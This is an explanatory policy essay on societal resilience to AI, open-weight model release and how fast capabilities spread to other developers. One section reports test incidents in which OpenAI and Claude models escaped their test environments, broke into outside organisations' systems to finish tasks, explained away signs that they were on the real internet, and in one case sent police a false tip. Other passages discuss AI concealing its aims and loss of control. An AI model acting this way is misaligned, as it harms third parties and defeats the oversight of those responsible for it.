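Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more systematic account of what society can do. They use "capability-modifying" for measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, such as training a model to refuse requests or limiting access to it. Adaptation means reducing the harm that follows, given which capabilities exist and how far they spread. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. By one estimate they cite, preparation receives 27 per cent of climate finance.

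"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as a chain of five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two stages, while adaptation can intervene at any of the other three. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

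Their main example is a criminal who uses AI for spear phishing, sending employees of an arms manufacturer messages tailored to deceive each of them.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing personal messages. | The company trains the model to refuse suspicious requests. |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model. | The company closes the accounts of customers who break its rules. |
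| Use | The criminal sends deceptive emails to the manufacturer's staff. | Avoidance: the manufacturer hides staff contact details, and governments make punishment likely. |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email, and the criminal gets secret files. | Defence: staff receive training and warnings, and need a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. | Remedy: the manufacturer keeps false documents among the real ones, and its government discourages engineers from working for the foreign state. |

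The last remedy works because documents seldom contain everything that a weapon's builders know.

If the criminal downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals, the measures in the first two rows fail but the others still work. They don't have to be perfect. If avoidance, defence and remedy each stop half of the attempts that reach them, only one attempt in eight does its full damage. For 100 builders who each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same protection would cut the risk of at least one catastrophe from 63 per cent to about 12 per cent. This assumes that the three measures fail independently, but a more capable AI might defeat several at once by finding the hidden contact details, writing better emails and spotting the false documents.

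Adaptation can also reduce harm without removing useful capabilities. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who study disease. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences burdens them much less.

Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. Societies have done this before, but slowly. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI may produce new dangers faster than institutions can complete these steps.

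### Lessons from computer security

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. When internet worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating software testing and distributing fixes faster, rather than by restricting access to computers.

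Some of the testing tools were far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders could test their own systems more thoroughly because they had deeper access. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted to one huge improvement in finding flaws, and did so without extraordinary restrictions. They admit the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites, and government help with security might have reduced the harm.

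Biological threats have no equally quick fix, so Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the other obstacles an attacker faces. A person with good instructions still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also recall how Congress responded to bomb-making instructions on the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned distributing any such instructions online. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, Congress moved from limiting diffusion to deterring use.

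These precedents show that restriction isn't the only way to handle a dangerous technology. But society learned to deal with worms and bombs partly from attacks it could survive. The first serious failure of biological defences might be a pathogen that kills millions, so governments would have to build much of the protection before they had past attacks to learn from.

Resilience appeals to people who disagree about how powerful AI will become, because measures such as better disease monitoring would be useful either way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay on their website AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They argued that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

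### Why governments neglect resilience

Resilience requires little work from AI companies but a lot from almost everyone else. Congress has to pass laws and provide money. Agencies have to cooperate, build warning systems and quickly tell schools, hospitals and small businesses what to do. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is bad at this because, over decades, it has accumulated procedures and ways to block decisions.

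A president can restrict a few AI companies without waiting for Congress. Restriction also seems fair to people, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that both sides of the AI debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the federal government has taken no concrete action on any of them.

DNA suppliers also have an economic reason to do too little checking of their orders unless governments pay them to do it or require it of all of them. A supplier that checks carefully pays the whole cost and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have caught a disease made with its DNA. Private money can help with part of the problem. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience to AI, but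 a foundation cannot compel suppliers to check their orders.

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that neglecting resilience makes harsh restrictions more likely. If civilian agencies cannot test a dangerous model or cope with its effects, national security officials will easily persuade political leaders to clamp down. Fear of an arbitrary ban may then discourage companies from telling the government about a dangerous capability. The government would learn of it later and have less time to prepare, so a badly designed restriction could shorten the next adaptation buffer.

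The United States has also been losing some of the expertise it would need. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) reports that federal agencies and Congress have cut trained staff, annual reports and expert forums on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Arnold and Mauroni think hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons get too much attention compared with weapons already in use, such as the chemical agent chloropicrin, which Russia has used in Ukraine. The cuts matter even to people who disagree with them about AI, because largely the same specialists would have to prepare for both kinds of weapons.

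### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the "bottlenecks" that slow its effects, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change.

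| | Pay little attention to bottlenecks | Take bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Take AI's potential seriously** | Expect superintelligence to transform society by itself | Want to reform institutions so that society can adapt (STABL's position) |
| **Take it less seriously** | Not discussed | Want to protect existing institutions and limit the use of AI |

Many heads of AI companies belong in the top left, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. Medicine shows how the other two positions differ. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Someone who wants to protect existing institutions might stop there, while under STABL, the next question would be how to test drugs faster.

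Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable AI to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend on alignment or nonproliferation alone. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central.

The bottlenecks that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise are a problem for this programme, because the stronger they are, the longer defenders will take to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers escape the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital has to find the money for a new security system, test it and train its staff, but a criminal can start using a new model the same day. Some organisations also adopt AI before they protect themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard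 against the risks. Resilience therefore depends heavily on the institutional reforms that STABL calls for, and these could easily take longer than a buffer lasts.

### Public policy with technical parts

Most of this programme is governance, but it applies more to hospitals, water companies and DNA suppliers than to AI developers. It can therefore offer some protection from a malicious developer who ignores every AI law. It can also reduce the harm from some careless developers' mistakes, because a well-defended power grid is harder to disrupt, whether deliberately or by accident.

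*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a model can become more dangerous when people combine it with other resources, such as sensitive biological data. A rule based on tests of the model alone could miss this danger, but controls on laboratory supplies could still stop a biological attack.

Engineers and scientists have to provide many of the defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, alongside assessing risks, building reliable systems and controlling them after release. It proposes research on how to repair flaws in critical infrastructure faster and screen DNA orders better.

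The technical and political work on screening depend on each other. Governments have to require screening everywhere, because otherwise a criminal can order from a supplier that doesn't do it, but the requirement does little if the software cannot recognise a disguised order. Alignment still matters, because a hospital that lets an AI repair its computers needs to be able to trust that AI.

### Fast progress and several threats at once

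Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She is pessimistic about how the world would cope if it had to face several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI within a few years. Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if the buffer is short or the necessary changes are difficult.

When threats arrive together, the same people may also have to prepare for all of them. Suppose three dangerous AI capabilities will be widely available in 18 months, and preparing for each would take one agency a year of its full attention. If the agency deals with them in turn, it will finish the first in time, the second six months late and the third 18 months late. If it divides its staff equally, all three will be 18 months late. More staff would help this agency much more than more forecasts.

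The time defenders need also varies greatly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, a comparatively easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used it privately to find and repair flaws in their software, and a few weeks' lead may have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take much longer. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions can give defenders only a few months, governments will have to start on biological defences well before a dangerous model exists, and spend heavily on a threat that nobody has yet demonstrated.

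How fast AI improves will depend partly on when it can do AI research by itself. STABL's founders doubt that it can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. The founders plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If newer models succeed, the buffers for many capabilities could shrink at the same time.

### AI that people cannot control

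Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument, but Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles (avoidance), require human approval and audits (defence), and remove a harmful AI from its position (remedy). These measures depend on people noticing the problem while they still have the power to act, so they offer much less protection against an AI that conceals its aims.

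*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilience could also help in sudden incidents. To contain an AI, a government might have to shut down critical infrastructure, which could kill many people. If hospitals and water systems could run for a while without their usual networks, a shutdown would be less deadly, and officials might be more willing to order one in time. Stronger defences might also keep an incident from growing until nobody could stop it.

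*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes such preparations as highly tractable compared with slowing AI development or solving alignment. That is probably true of backup systems, which are useful in any disaster. But preparing for an AI that people can still switch off is much easier than preparing for a superintelligence that has planned around their defences. If such a superintelligence is a real danger, resilience cannot replace solving alignment or halting AI development.

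### Restricting release while society prepares

Supporters of adaptation allow for temporary restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues recommend "staged release", in which a company gradually gives more people access to a new model, because it gives society more time to adapt.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases the decision to publish a model's weights partly on society's defences. It weighs the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they would use it against the harm society could absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in two years, once DNA screening and computer security had improved.

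Under this approach, restrictions have a purpose and a possible end. But they could become permanent if governments use the delay as an excuse not to prepare, because the condition for lifting them would never be met. Officials could also keep moving the threshold, because the framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. A government could reduce this danger by naming the defences it is waiting for and funding them when it imposes the delay.

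Withholding a model can also hinder the people who build those defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that defenders with their own copy of a model can adapt it to local needs and respond faster without relying on a central provider. Releasing the weights lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

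## The case for open release, and doubts about who the irresponsible developers are

Many technology companies believe that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. If they are right, restricting AI to a few developers makes everyone less safe. Other critics question whether those few developers are careful, because in 2026 two leading developers admitted that their own AI had broken into other organisations' computers.

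### The July 2026 letter

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models.

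On 24 July a group of companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia's copy of the first version lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

Part of their case is economic. Open-weight models are cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories also make three arguments about safety:

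- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.
- When anyone can examine a model, more people can find its flaws and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to respond to harm that has occurred.

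Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the smaller companies build products on models that others have paid to train. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about safety, though this does not make the signatories' arguments wrong.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has the opposite commercial interest, did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He saw no safety benefit in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could keep secret.

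Amodei did not accept that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable enough model might need only widely available materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case. He proposed compulsory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide to be effective, so China would have to agree to them.

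Neither side wanted to ban open-weight models as a category. They disagreed about whether governments should wait for evidence of harm or require evidence of safety first.

### Defenders who could not use closed models

A week before the letter, Hugging Face described an attack that seemed to support the argument about defenders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into part of the company's network and obtained some internal data and credentials. Investigators had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done.

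To investigate an attack, Hugging Face first tried leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack code, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

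The case shows that safeguards can get in defenders' way, but publishing weights is not the only remedy. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved security teams more freedom to use its models. If programmes like this worked well, defenders could get help without attackers getting the weights. But a company has to apply and be accepted, preferably before it is attacked, and a small business may not know it needs to. The case is also weak evidence about biology, where defenders need vaccines and protective equipment more than a better way to read computer records.

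### Concentration of power

Even if restrictions kept AI away from terrorists, they would leave a few companies and governments to decide who may use it and for what. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". People with a copy of the weights own their AI, as yeomen owned their land, but customers of a closed model have to accept whatever terms the company sets. When the Trump administration temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos, customers could do nothing about it. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it through a similar block.

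However, publishing weights spreads the ability to use AI much more than the ability to build it. Alexander points out that people who download a model cannot become frontier developers, because they lack the compute to improve on it. They depend on somebody to publish the next one. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights in August 2026, and seven of those eight came from China.

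Open weights therefore protect well against a company that overcharges its customers or cuts them off, but much less well against a small group that seizes power with superintelligence, the danger that lowered Forethought's scores for 2027. Such a group would have a better model than anyone could download, and far more chips to run it on. Amodei's proposal would also preserve much of the benefit of open weights, since he would exempt less capable models from testing.

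### The leading developers' own record

Karnofsky's plan, like most proposals for defending with safe AI, relies on the leading developers being more careful than those behind them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later called this as much a failure of alignment as of security. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research more than two months earlier.

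The disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but another recognised a real company and carried on. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

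Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models. In September, after finding a fourth case, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm in order to finish a task. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Less serious incidents followed. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* covered another disclosure in September. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some government sites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered the practical effects minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting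 the tip "unacceptable".

These disclosures are poor evidence about whether OpenAI and Anthropic are more or less careful than other developers. Both companies searched their records and published what they found, while a developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose. The most serious incidents also happened when the companies had told their models to hack something and had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found no sign that its models had worked together, hidden what they did or pursued aims beyond the task.

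But the incidents do show that a leading developer can run a dangerous system without adequate precautions, which is the kind of carelessness that matters here. Some of the people involved seem to agree that the problem goes beyond individual mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, who had signed a call for the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about intense competition as well as fast progress.

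If the leading developers are part of the danger, excluding everyone else removes only some of it. Suppose five leading developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 50 later ones each have a 1 per cent chance. If their failures are independent, the total risk of at least one catastrophe is 53 per cent. Keeping out all 50 later developers would still leave a risk of 23 per cent.

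These incidents don't support publishing weights. If OpenAI could not contain its own model, there is little reason to think that thousands of people with copies would do better. The incidents lend more support to MIRI's view that nobody is ready to build much more powerful AI, or to stricter regulation of the leading companies.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander is neutral about open-weight models, and his case against campaigning for a ban now has three steps:

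1. Nobody yet knows how to align AI. The big companies do not have a safe technology that hobbyists with open models are about to ruin, so open models are not the main source of takeover risk.
2. If the companies do solve alignment, their closed models will be about six months ahead of the best open ones. Aligned AI would have that long to warn people and help them prepare, and defenders would keep an advantage afterwards.
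3. Criminals and terrorists are a more pressing worry, but their first successes with AI will probably be small. Governments will then react strongly, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The second step depends on whether the lead lasts and whether defenders use it well. Mozilla estimates the lag at about four months rather than six. Both are much shorter than the time biological defences need.

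The third step depends on a small disaster happening before a large one, and Alexander admits that AI may improve too fast for that. To support his view, he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He also expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A rough calculation shows when more frequent attacks would give enough warning. Suppose the first attempt has to come after AI has made attacks twice as deadly but before it makes them about a thousand times as deadly, nine doublings later. If attempts happen at random at a steady average rate, the chance that none occurs during those nine doublings is as follows.

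| Average rate of attempts | Deadliness doubles every four months | Deadliness doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 22% | 69% |
| One a year | 5% | 47% |

These rates are only illustrative. An early warning is very likely if progress is slower and attacks are more frequent. But if progress is faster, the first attempt has almost a 50% chance of coming when AI is already extremely dangerous, even if there are twice as many attempts.

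People also have to recognise a warning when it comes. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. If a terrorist used an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators might never learn that AI had helped.

Alexander cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of how strongly people react after a disaster, but the official response was fairly mild. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October the administration began requiring AI companies to tell affected parties about security incidents and to deal with them. Nobody had died, and the attacker was not an open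 model, so a deadly attack with an open model might well provoke a ban. But if the first disaster is small enough to survive, governments may respond with only a reporting rule.

### What a government can still do after a mistake

Waiting is riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can recall open weights after their release. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI switched off the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and stopped its researchers from using it. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal tests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, closed their accounts and reported them. None of these measures would work on a model that people had already downloaded, because they would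 control the copy and could remove its safeguards.

In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia answers that misuse is not unique to open systems and that people must manage it wherever they deploy advanced AI. Both kinds of system can be misused, but the remedies differ. Officials can locate a company, question its employees and take away its revenue, which may not be possible with an anonymous person who has a copy of the weights.

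The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic show the advantage of dealing with known companies, but also that even a cooperative company is hard to hold responsible if the law does not clearly apply to what it did. Both companies told the Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of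 its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers tests like these.

The original developer of an open-weight model is usually a known company too, so a government can require tests before the company publishes the weights, as Amodei proposes. The American government has little power over a developer in China, however. After publication, a government can only pursue the people who misuse the model, if it can find them.

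Such a rule would depend heavily on the quality of the tests, and Anthropic's own checks missed misalignment that the company later found in its models. A company can still restrict or withdraw a closed model if a problem appears after testing. It can't withdraw an open-weight model once the weights are released, so regulators would need a larger margin of safety before allowing the release.

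## How fast capabilities spread from leading developers to others

Testing a model before release can lead a company to keep its weights private, but it doesn't stop other developers from training a model with the same abilities. Recent measurements suggest that they need months rather than years to do so, which would leave governments less time to prepare and researchers less time to work on alignment.

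### Why a given ability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the spread of AI with a simple model based on compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training computation. Efficiency rises because each dollar buys more computation and because better algorithms need less of it for the same result. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

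Rising efficiency has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the developers who spend the most can go further than before.

Each year, a given level of performance requires less spending on training computation, and the same spending produces better performance. The progress that brings today's frontier within reach of small developers therefore also advances the frontier.

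MIRI's treaty proposal reports that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, and Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Together, these trends imply that the cost of a given ability falls roughly 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $240 million a year from now.

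| Years from now | Cost of training the same model | What $1 billion buys, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $236 million | $4.2 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $18 billion |
| 3 | $13 million | $76 billion |
| 4 | $3.1 million | $324 billion |
| 5 | $0.7 million | $1.4 trillion |

If a model costs $1 billion to train today, a company with $50 million could train it about two years from now, and a research group with $1 million could do so in nearly five. By then, a developer still spending $1 billion would get what $1 trillion buys today. These figures cover only the computation for one successful training run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

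Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers with the largest budgets will usually encounter a dangerous capability first. Governments can therefore learn about most new dangers by watching a few companies, and those companies can use their better models to build defences before others catch up.

Some dangers could arise without this early warning. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, needed roughly a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. A specialised biological model might therefore be dangerous even if it used far less computation than the leading models. A leading developer may also miss a capability of its own model until customers discover it.

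A lead is worth less when better performance stops making a practical difference. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later developers could catch up and keep up. A lead may also be worth little once others have a model that can help make a pathogen, because the leader's better model may still be unable to find a cure.

### Whether smaller developers gain as much

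Pilz and colleagues doubt the example's assumption that every developer benefits equally from new methods. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When companies keep their methods secret, ideas spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips, so they probably pay less for computation than their customers do.

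The largest developers had also been doubling their spending on training every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues. If they kept doing so, the thousandfold spending gap between the $1 billion developer and the $1 million research group would grow to about 5,000-fold by the time the group could train the developer's original model.

However, some followers have done much better than this suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25. The two models have similar overall scores, although Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computation. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the computation required would have fallen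 by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but even if it were three times too high, algorithmic progress at that rate would not explain the difference.

Copying probably explains part of how quickly other developers catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new approach, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Distillation helps them close it faster. Kimi K2.5 may also be better at tests than at other work, a problem that affects most measurements of the lag.

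The companies that keep up in this way are large. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the success of Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, to long experience, since it was founded in 2019 and released its first language model in 2021. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its record shows that an experienced, well-funded company can stay close to the frontier, but it is poor evidence about a group of ten people, who cannot afford many experiments and may not know which published ideas work at large scale.

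### Measurements of the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements since 2025. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured hacking ability. Another comparison from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

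| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
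| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day since the start of the year, then found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open-weight model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the estimated lag grew from four months to six.

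A different calculation supports the longer figure. The best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

The three-month average from October 2025 hides large differences between models. By Epoch AI's count, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

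AISI tested each model's hacking ability on 70 short tasks that required particular skills, with five attempts at each. It also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

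The 17-benchmark comparison measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test, such as 50 per cent, and an open-weight model first reaching the same score. It includes about 110 such intervals. The averages are approximate because developers reported some of the older scores themselves and not every organisation tested every model.

### Why the estimates disagree

Public test questions can get into a model's training data, and developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Either way, the model's score rises by more than its usefulness does. The 17-benchmark comparison suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more, since their models' lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

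CAISI found a similar pattern in software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private test is also harder, which probably accounts for some of the difference. More informally, Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but that they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

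Private tests can also exaggerate how far open-weight models lag behind leading models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Errors in how these companies run a model can lower its score.

Most published figures understate how long it takes for a new capability to become available for anyone to download, because they start counting when a closed model is released rather than when its training ends. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Fable. Counting from the end of training, a 114-day delay would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight. Models that never become public can't be included in the comparison.

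The effort testers put in can matter even more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking task models could complete. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, newer models would take about ten months to improve that much, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. Testing models with unequal effort could therefore hide the lag or double it. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. By contrast, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* points out that Moonshot's own scores for that model all came from its most expensive setting.

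The lag also depends on when researchers measure it, because it is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows until the next open-weight release. The engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked open-weight models released since May 2024 and found that most were two to six months behind on release, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and by then the lag had grown to 93 days.

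Researchers also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, and Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast after each major change in AI methods. But in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes the lag as fairly stable, at 6 to 18 months.

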